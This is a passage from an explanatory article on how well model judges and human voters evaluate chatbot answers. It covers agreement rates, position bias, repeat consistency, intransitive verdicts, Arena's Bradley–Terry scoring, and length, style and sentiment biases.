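| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is 29 points better than GPT-4o at finding the correct answer, but less than two points better at matching MT-Bench's voters. All 21 judges agreed with the voters between 79% and 85% of the time, probably because most of the remaining disagreement comes from voters disagreeing with one another. Researchers can still use these votes to identify a bad judge, but no longer to tell which of two good judges is better.

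Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the agreement rates and κ to chance, but ties seem to explain much of it. They exclude human ties from the agreement rate but appear to include them in κ. With two evenly balanced choices, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70, not 0.49. GPT-4's 66% agreement in 2023, which did include ties, gives a κ of almost exactly 0.49 if chance agreement is one third.

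The MT-Bench answers come from models that are now more than three years old, and agreement can be lower on newer answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested judges on chat answers that contain adverts, with ties allowed. A majority vote of eight model judges matched only 48% to 50% of the human verdicts. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did better than the majority vote after training on human preferences for such answers. This suggests that the judges' low agreement came more from missing information about what these users wanted than from limited ability.

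The 48% to 50% can't replace the 2023 figures as a general estimate for chat, because answers with adverts are a special case.

### When readers barely agree

Agreement rates are least informative when people barely agree with each other. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, model judges preferred the reasoning models' short stories in 98% of pairs, but the seven readers gave those stories only 55% of their votes. Two readers had the same overall preference only 52% of the time, barely more than chance, and α averaged 0.07 across all the questions they answered.

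Since the judges nearly always chose the reasoning model, they must have agreed with roughly 55% of the readers' votes, which is more than the readers agreed with one another. By the usual comparison, the judges would count as at least as good as a person. But on Arena's scale, the readers' votes give the reasoning models a lead of about 36 points, while the judges' verdicts give them a lead of about 700. The formula used for MT-Bench puts the ceiling on agreement at only about 60% here, so even a very lopsided judge can't score far below it.

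Part of the gap comes from the design. Readers had to pick a story even if they had no preference, which pushes their results towards an even split. With the judges, a story won if its average score was even slightly higher.

The readers don't seem to have been careless, as they typically spent about two to seven minutes on a pair, depending on the reader. All seven agreed on three pairs, and not always in favour of the reasoning model. They mostly seem to have valued different things. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another only 37%. For six of the seven, overall preference closely followed at least one of the five qualities they were judging, such as engagement or authenticity. The quality that mattered most varied from reader to reader.

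The judges had passed an earlier check, in which their scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings of 97 earlier stories. Those stories included work by people and by much weaker models, so the differences in quality were easier to see. When the judges compared strong models, they matched the readers' preference in only 30% of the DeepSeek pairs. Doing well on stories of unequal quality therefore doesn't show that a judge can choose between two good ones.

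### Comparing a judge with a held-out person

Many studies measure how often a judge agrees with the majority of several people, then compare that with the agreement between two individuals. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care. The model judge matched their majority 81.3% of the time (κ = 0.64), while κ between the people was 0.52. Matching the majority was easier than matching another individual, because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks.

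*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that replacing individual people's verdicts with their majority verdict raised α by 0.08 on average, with the texts and the model's verdicts unchanged.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, give people the same advantage. They leave out one person at a time and measure how well that person agrees with the median rating of the others. They then calculate

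gap = (held-out person's agreement with the others) − (judge's agreement with the whole group)

If the gap is positive, people are ahead. Unlike the 90% in the MT-Bench study, a person's own rating never counts towards the target.

They applied this to three software tasks in which people and models grade work on a scale. One task was to rate how well 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes, explain the reason for the change. On the messages the six human raters disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, far above the raters' agreement with one another, which was 0.40. A held-out human rater scored 0.57, which removed most of GPT-4's lead, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

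Comparing a judge with human raters only on items the raters disputed also inflates the judge's advantage. Choosing items because the raters disagreed on them lowers the raters' scores, but not the score of a judge who had no part in the selection. To measure this effect, He and colleagues treated one human rater as the judge and selected the summaries of computer code on which the other two disagreed. That person appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

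Across all items, the held-out person did better than the best judge from the original studies on all three tasks, though the gap on code readability could have been due to chance. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve the results. Two systems that combine several model verdicts matched people on readability, but not on most of the other measures.

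A model judge can do as well as a person on a held-out test. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used a similar test on persuasive arguments, with 288 participants. In 84% of cases, the model judge matched the rest of the group at least as well as the excluded person did.

This method needs several people to judge the same answers, which is rare for chat. An Arena battle has a single voter, and the MT-Bench study had about 1.6 votes for each pair of answers. Researchers sometimes use a baseline from another study instead. For example, *MindTailor* (2026) compares agreement on its emotional-support answers with the 63% and 81% from 2023, although those figures measure how often graduate students agreed about quite different answers.

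Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people compare 120 pairs of answers that six models had written to 20 prompts. They left out one person who agreed less with the rest, which slightly raises the human baseline. They scored each of the remaining five people against the other four, and each model judge against all five, using a version of κ that gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

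The five people scored between 0.30 and 0.41, and the six judges between 0.21 and 0.32. The best judge, DiffusionGemma, was near the bottom of the human range. The judges included small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the strongest models available. Most disagreements between people (63%) were again between a tie and a winner. When a judge and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 69% to 75% of the time, depending on the judge.

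## Checking whether verdicts are consistent

Researchers need human votes to measure agreement, but they can check consistency by comparing a judge's verdicts with one another. They can show the judge the same two answers in reverse order, ask it to repeat a judgment, or look for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Swapping the answers

A consistent judge gives the same verdict when the two answers swap places, whether it picks one of them or calls a tie. One reversal may be chance, but a judge that keeps picking whichever answer comes first has a position bias.

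Zheng and colleagues made their 2023 test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The few remaining cases were format errors. Random reversals would have split about evenly between the two positions, but GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 24 pairs and the second in only 4. When the two answers were identical, the judges always returned a tie.

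Part of Claude-v1's bias was apparently towards the label "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it now favoured the second answer more often than the first.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt (a win for A, a win for B and a tie) raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%.

Zheng and colleagues suggested two remedies for position bias. The more cautious one, which they used when comparing GPT-4 with people, is to judge every pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. This takes twice as many calls, and a judge as biased as Claude-v1 would turn three quarters of such close pairs into ties. The other is to judge each pair once, in random order, as Arena does with its voters.

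### How newer judges do

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the swap test on 13 models with 650 questions. Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. This is how often the verdict changed with the order:

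| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The paper's abstract says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both failed in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but its detailed results give 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.

The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. They measure something different because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so that nobody could repeat a verdict from memory. The 33.2% includes ordinary disagreement between two people as well as any position bias, so it doesn't show that one person would contradict themselves that often.

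Some of the models' inconsistency seems to come from applying different criteria to different pairs. When a judge wrote a set of criteria for each question and then applied it to every pair of answers, reversals fell by about 16%.

A verdict can also change by chance between two calls. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated chance from position by sending 439 pairs to each judge twice in the same order and once with the answers swapped. They then calculated

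excess = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change on plain repetition

A judge that changes 14% of its verdicts when the two answers are swapped and 9% when the same comparison is repeated has an excess of 5 percentage points. The five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had an excess of at most 6 points. Two older OpenAI models had excesses of 37 and 21 points.

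Position bias has therefore nearly disappeared from current judges on pairs like these, where one answer is usually clearly better. It may be larger on pairs as close as those in Feng and colleagues' hard version.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. These cost far less to run, but all eight had a position bias, and for seven of them the excess was 8 to 24 points. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the bias but doubles the cost.

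The direction of position bias varies between models, so developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. GPT-4 favoured the first answer, but *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length favoured the last one, more strongly on questions of preference than on factual questions.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that the same model tended to favour the first text in one task and the second in another. GPT-5.4 mini compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When its verdict changed with the order of the texts, it had favoured the first one 97% of the time for the school texts, but 3% of the time for the essays.

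### Position effects in human votes

An answer's position can also influence people. Voters in Arena's converted chats leaned towards the answer on the left, but published figures for the size of the effect are hard to find.

Most of the published evidence on human position bias comes from people choosing from lists. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that position influenced which answers people chose on question-and-answer sites, and that the effect grew with the number of answers shown. The bias may therefore be smaller with only two answers side by side. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), which also used choices from lists, found a stronger position bias in people than in most of the AI agents tested.

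### Repeating the judgment

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. To measure this, a researcher sends one prompt many times and calculates

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

If a judge picks A in 43 of 50 runs, its flip rate is 14%. The two small judges in Yagubyan's 50-run experiment had an average flip rate of 13.6%. Each gave the same verdict every time on about three tasks in ten, but had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1 mini's most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs.

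Two runs disagree more often than the flip rate suggests. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two runs disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.

Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which makes verdicts more likely to flip. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias probably caused some of the flips. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning also changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

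Taking the majority verdict over several runs makes a judge more consistent. If a judge gives its usual verdict 80% of the time, the majority of three runs matches that verdict 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs 99% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, though the least stable tasks needed 15.

In Lukassen and colleagues' test, the 2026 language models repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on the 439 pairs and at least 97% on a separate set of maths and science questions.

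Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, though. Tev1, one of the typed decision models, gave the same verdict on every repeated pair but changed 24% of its verdicts when the answers switched places. A majority vote over 11 runs in the same order would not remove this bias.

### Which reversals affect a ranking

A judge that often reverses its verdicts on close pairs can still rank models well. Under Bradley–Terry, if A's strength score is higher than B's by Δ, then

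ln P(A beats B) − ln P(B beats A) = Δ

Reversing a verdict therefore changes the scores' fit to that vote by Δ. Δ is 2.30 for two models 400 points apart on Arena's scale but about 0.01 for two models 2 points apart, so a reversal between the closer pair hardly matters.

Brocai and Becker tested this with six small judges on the school texts and the essays, which gave 12 results. A judge's overall consistency correlated only loosely with how well its ranking matched the human one (0.56, which could be chance with so few results). Consistency on the pairs that people had rated furthest apart correlated much more strongly (0.90).

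Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs of school texts when their order was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the human ranking almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

This is reassuring for someone sorting strong models from weak ones, but less so for someone comparing models at the top of Arena's table, where most pairs are close. A judge that can only distinguish answers of very different quality would be of little use there.

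### Looking for cycles

To look for cycles, a researcher takes three answers to the same prompt and has the judge compare all three pairs. Without ties, there are eight possible sets of verdicts, and two of them are cycles. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Ties allow a milder contradiction, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This can happen without a mistake if A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, but only the combined difference is large enough to notice. Studies often count both this and cycles as "non-transitive", so a high rate may include few cycles. In Brocai and Becker's data, cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge, while the milder contradictions made up 4% to 29%.

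In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in judgments of chat answers. They had two language-model judges compare AlpacaEval answers from four sets of three models, and averaged each judge's preferences over both answer orders. GPT-4 Turbo contradicted itself on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were clearly unequal and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself on 21% to 23% of instructions in every set, not far below the rate expected from random choices.

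Position bias caused many of these contradictions, but not all. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions occurred even though all three of its verdicts stayed the same when the two answers switched positions.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. The win rates still didn't quite fit a single scale. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the models being judged, came out even with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

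Small mismatches like this make a ranking depend on its baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings.

They addressed this by comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, a modest gain that required many more comparisons. They also designed a tournament that matches each new model with opponents near its estimated level. Adding a model to a 20-model table then takes about 5 matchups instead of 19, with nearly the same results.

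### Breaking the ties

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tackled the contradictions that involve ties. The usual rule treats a reversal as a tie even if the judge was confident in one order and nearly undecided in the other. TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities that the judge gave each verdict in the two orders. For example:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
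| B shown first | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The two verdicts conflict, so the usual rule gives a tie. TrustJudge gives the win to A.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, TrustJudge reduced the share of small groups of answers with contradictory verdicts from 15.2% to 4.4%. Part of that drop is expected because most of the contradictions involved ties and the method produces fewer ties. Wang and colleagues also report that more verdicts were correct. But they counted every tie as wrong when one answer was better, so even breaking ties at random would have increased the number of correct verdicts.

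Fewer contradictions don't always mean a better judge. Xu and colleagues found that having the judge reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitive verdicts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning made pairwise verdicts more accurate but less transitive.

### Does one score per model fit Arena's votes?

Researchers can test whether the models' win rates against each other in Arena are consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. They can't look for cycles in the votes on each prompt, because a visitor normally compares only two answers to it.

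Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, did this with 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They suspected that one score per model would fail for close relatives, such as two versions of the same model. To test this, they added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

ln(odds that A beats B) = k × (a − b)

Here a and b are the two models' scores. For unrelated models, k is fixed at 1. A larger k means votes between two models are more lopsided than their scores imply.

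| Relationship | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to leads of 105 and 73 points.

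Thurstone's idea that impressions vary from one occasion to the next could explain this. Two unrelated models may differ in tone, layout and content, so the result depends heavily on the voter's taste and the prompt. Two versions of one model share most of those features, so variation in how voters respond to them affects both versions equally and cancels out. The few remaining differences decide the vote, and the better version wins more reliably. In the votes from 2025, pairs of models with more similarly worded answers did produce more lopsided results.

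The size of the effect depends on how Bakshi and colleagues treated ties. Related models tied more often, with ties in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. The multipliers in the table exclude ties. Including every tie lowered the multiplier for versions to about 1.2. A set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, but was too small to measure each multiplier precisely.

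Correcting for these relationships barely changed the leaderboard. The old and new orders had a rank correlation of 0.9999, and no model's score changed by more than 8 points, because about 89% of the votes compared unrelated models. The correction also matters little when two scores are almost equal. Even a multiplier of 1.37 would raise the win rate implied by a 7-point lead only from 51.0% to 51.4%.

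Inconsistency matters more to a developer measuring how much better a new version is than the old one. Bakshi and colleagues' simulations suggest that about 260 votes comparing the two versions directly would measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. An estimate based on votes against other opponents would stay about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were collected.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

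A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes all three checks, because swapping the answers or repeating the comparison doesn't change which answer is longer, and preferences based on length can't form a cycle.

Inconsistency puts a minimum on the error rate. If a judge gives two different verdicts on the same pair, at least one of them is wrong, assuming there is a right one. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 35% of the pairs in the 2023 swap test, so at least 17.5% of its verdicts were wrong. The check can't show how many of the consistent verdicts were also wrong.

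The more inconsistent of Feng and colleagues' 13 judges also made more errors on tests with known answers, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. But the judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a much more capable model will usually be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the more consistent of two equally capable judges is also more accurate.

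In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small models that run on a local computer. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people independently scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% of answers | 92.3% of answers |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
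| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |

Llama 3 8B repeated its own verdicts more often, but its scores were further from the human ones, averaging 23 points too high. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the gap, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.967.

Both judges are far weaker than the ones developers would choose in 2026, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the low correlations are limited evidence about current judges. But they show that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly even when those verdicts have little relation to what people think.

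Consistency can still be useful when nobody has human labels. Qian and colleagues combined the verdicts of several judges in one Bradley–Terry model and gave each judge k its own noise level, σₖ:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/σₖ))

The model estimates each judge's noise level from the verdicts alone and gives less noisy judges more influence on the ranking. In a test on news summaries, the less noisy judges produced fewer cycles and tended to match human ratings better. The combined ranking's correlation with human ratings rose only slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505.

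Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove a bias that most of the judges share. If most judges consistently favor longer answers, those answers may rank higher as a result. Only outside evidence, such as human labels, could show that a dissenting minority was right.

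## Finding biases in human voters and model judges

A judge that usually picks the longer answer may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. Researchers can try to tell these apart by changing an answer's length or tone while keeping its content, adjusting the verdicts statistically, or comparing how different judges rate the same answer. None of these methods is perfect, because changing an answer's style often changes how useful it is.

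### Padding and length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested model judges for length bias by padding 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the unpadded one. GPT-4 failed on 2 of the 23 answers (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 (91.3%).

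Lukassen and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026, using 500 maths and science questions. They sometimes padded the worse answer in a pair and sometimes the better one. GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured padded answers, but all five language models from 2026 were biased against them. When the better answer was padded, each of the five switched to the worse answer in at least 5% of cases, beyond what chance would explain.

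Lukassen and colleagues count a preference for unpadded answers as a bias too. That is debatable, because both answers in each pair were meant to be correct, and padding makes an answer worse to read. But their design fixes a flaw in older tests, which padded only the worse answers and so made a judge that favors unpadded answers look accurate.

Current model judges may penalize padding and still prefer long answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models rank answers to doctors' questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, after controlling for which model wrote it. Longer medical answers may also cover more of what a doctor needs to know, so the preference could reflect good judgment, bias or both.

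One way to narrow this down is to measure content separately from length. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, using 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers choose between two answers with citations to a scientific question. Hou and colleagues had four open-weight models judge the same pairs. They then estimated how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning when the other features stayed the same. One feature was how much content it had that the other answer lacked.

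Researchers voting on SciArena showed no clear preference for length. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference that could be due to chance. One with more unique content was 4.2 points more likely to win. Two of the four model judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, strongly preferred longer answers even with content held equal, and all four favored unique content much more than people did. Adding a prompt instruction to counter length bias changed at most 3% of the judges' verdicts.

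Citations also affected people and models differently. A wider range of sources raised people's preference for an answer by 1.8 points, while a large number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Varied sources raised the model judges' preference by 5.2 to 7.5 points, although the models, unlike the people, couldn't open the sources. Skywork-Critic 70B, a model trained to judge, also penalised a large number of citations, by 12.8 points.

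### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline, initially did not correct for length bias because its designers had found similar biases in people. But as the leaderboard became popular, it turned out that developers could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

Dubois and colleagues added just one sentence to the prompt of the model under test, asking it to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

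Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from three things:

ln(odds that the model beats the baseline) = model + φ × tanh(d/s) + instruction

The model term measures how good the model is overall. The instruction term accounts for some models being better than others at particular tasks, such as coding. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length sways the judge. The tanh function flattens as d grows, so when one answer is already much longer than the other, making it even longer has little further effect.

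To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and leave the other terms unchanged. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which gives an uncorrected win rate of 65%. Without that term, the corrected win rate is 50%.

These are the win rates before and after the correction:

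| Model under test | Told to be concise | Normal | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, uncorrected | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), uncorrected | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), corrected | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1, uncorrected | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

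The correction removes most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from longer answers, but Claude 2.1 still gains five points. Some of this remaining gain may be deserved, since a more detailed answer can be more useful.

A developer could exploit a correction like this by cutting off every answer that the model was doing badly on, so that its worst answers were also its shortest. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues discourage this by adding a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only what remains to length.

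On the leaderboard, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, whose answers were often shorter. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Open models trained on preference judgments lost the most, which suggests that some of their developers had benefited from the length bias, deliberately or not.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's scores weren't corrected for length at the time. The closer match suggests that length influenced the judge more than it influenced voters, but voters may have been biased by length too.

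### Style control on Arena

Arena applies the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The equation becomes

ln(odds that A beats B) = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here a and b are again the two models' strength scores. Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and the matching γ measures how much that difference sways voters. The software estimates the scores and the γs together from the same votes.

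Each difference is relative to the total:

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B), then normalised

A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02).

Length mattered far more than formatting. The last two columns of this table assume that normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of one, which is the usual meaning:

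| Feature | γ | Arena points per standard deviation | Chance of beating an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50.5% |

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are typically longer by one standard deviation. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length. That leaves A with a lead of 27 points, so we would expect A to win about 54% of the time if the answers were equally long.

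The estimates depend on which features are in the equation. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher coefficient included some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length may likewise include the effect of something LMSYS didn't measure, such as how much useful content an answer has. This could explain why Arena's visitors seem to favour length while SciArena's researchers don't, since Hou and colleagues included a measure of content. But the voters and questions were also different.

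Style control changed some ranks a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first. Users had complained that GPT-4o mini ranked too high and Claude too low, and LMSYS presented these results as an explanation.

Style control remained in use in 2026. *Text style control is out of sync*, by andreferretti, pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash, added to Arena in May 2026, was missing from a published dataset, and a member of Arena's staff updated the dataset. On the search leaderboard, however, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently. This implies that style control was the default on at least some other leaderboards at the time.

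### Cheerful answers

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to length and layout as aspects of style that might win votes. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

These win rates aren't adjusted for model quality, and the best models may also have written in the most cheerful tone. After LMArena adjusted for the model, length and formatting, the effect of tone looked much smaller. The coefficients ranged from 0.03 for a very positive tone to −0.04 for a negative one, compared with 0.24 for length. Emojis had almost no effect.

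Voters also don't always dislike negative answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. As Arena suggests, this is probably because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them, which made an insulting answer the better one.

LMArena's labels don't separate flattery from ordinary friendliness or record how confident an answer sounds. The results therefore can't show how often voters choose a wrong answer because it agrees with them or sounds confident.

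Emotional tone also affects model judges, though not necessarily in the same direction. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges with maths and science answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer was the emotional one, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model, which returns only probabilities, fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were also biased, and no less than those from 2024.

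Some of the judges' reaction may be reasonable. Clarity was what made one answer in each pair better, and an angry or fearful rewrite could easily make a maths solution less clear. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed nearly every language model's verdict while others changed almost none, which fits this explanation. To be sure, the researchers would need people to judge the same answers.

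### Factual errors that voters miss

The most worrying possibility is that style hides mistakes. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* by planting errors in machine-written answers, so they knew which answers were wrong. They then showed the answers to crowdworkers, experts and model judges. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

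In July 2026, Arena published a much larger check of real conversations. Software extracted more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 battles, keeping only those verifiable on the web. AI agents then searched for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena had adjusted these estimates to match a set of carefully checked claims.

About 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles were true. Answers averaged five claims each, so there were roughly two false claims in every three answers. The models that people liked best were only slightly more accurate than the others. Arena found that Anthropic's models were generally better liked and OpenAI's newest ones generally more factual.

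Voters may notice a small mistake and still prefer the answer because it is more helpful, so the weak relationship doesn't prove that they overlook errors. Arena's method also averages over an answer's claims, so a wrong date in a biography counts as much as a wrong drug dose. But the result fits Arena's earlier expert check, in which graduate students with a search engine caught errors that ordinary voters had missed.

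Arena now offers a ranking that combines human votes with factual accuracy. In each battle with checkable claims, the answer with the higher average probability of truth wins on accuracy, and a larger gap counts as a clearer win. The software then finds the scores that best fit both the votes and these accuracy results, giving accuracy a 25% weight. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model could avoid losing on accuracy by saying nothing, though it would then lose the human votes.

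Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says that users have to switch this correction on. It describes the correction as a more direct way than style control to address the worry that voters will pick a well-presented answer full of mistakes. This seems right where a claim can be checked, but about a quarter of text battles contained no checkable claim.

Model judges can also miss errors, as GPT-4 did when it graded maths in 2023. Newer judges catch more of them, at least on questions with a definite answer. Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning in the better of two answers but left its final result correct. The median typed decision model lowered its probability for that answer by 0.83, so these judges usually detected the flaw. Model judges may do worse on broader tasks. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences did not correlate with more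 concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

### Do model judges favour their own answers?

Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges favour their own answers by comparing the win rates that the judges and people gave to the same models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether models have a bias towards their own answers.

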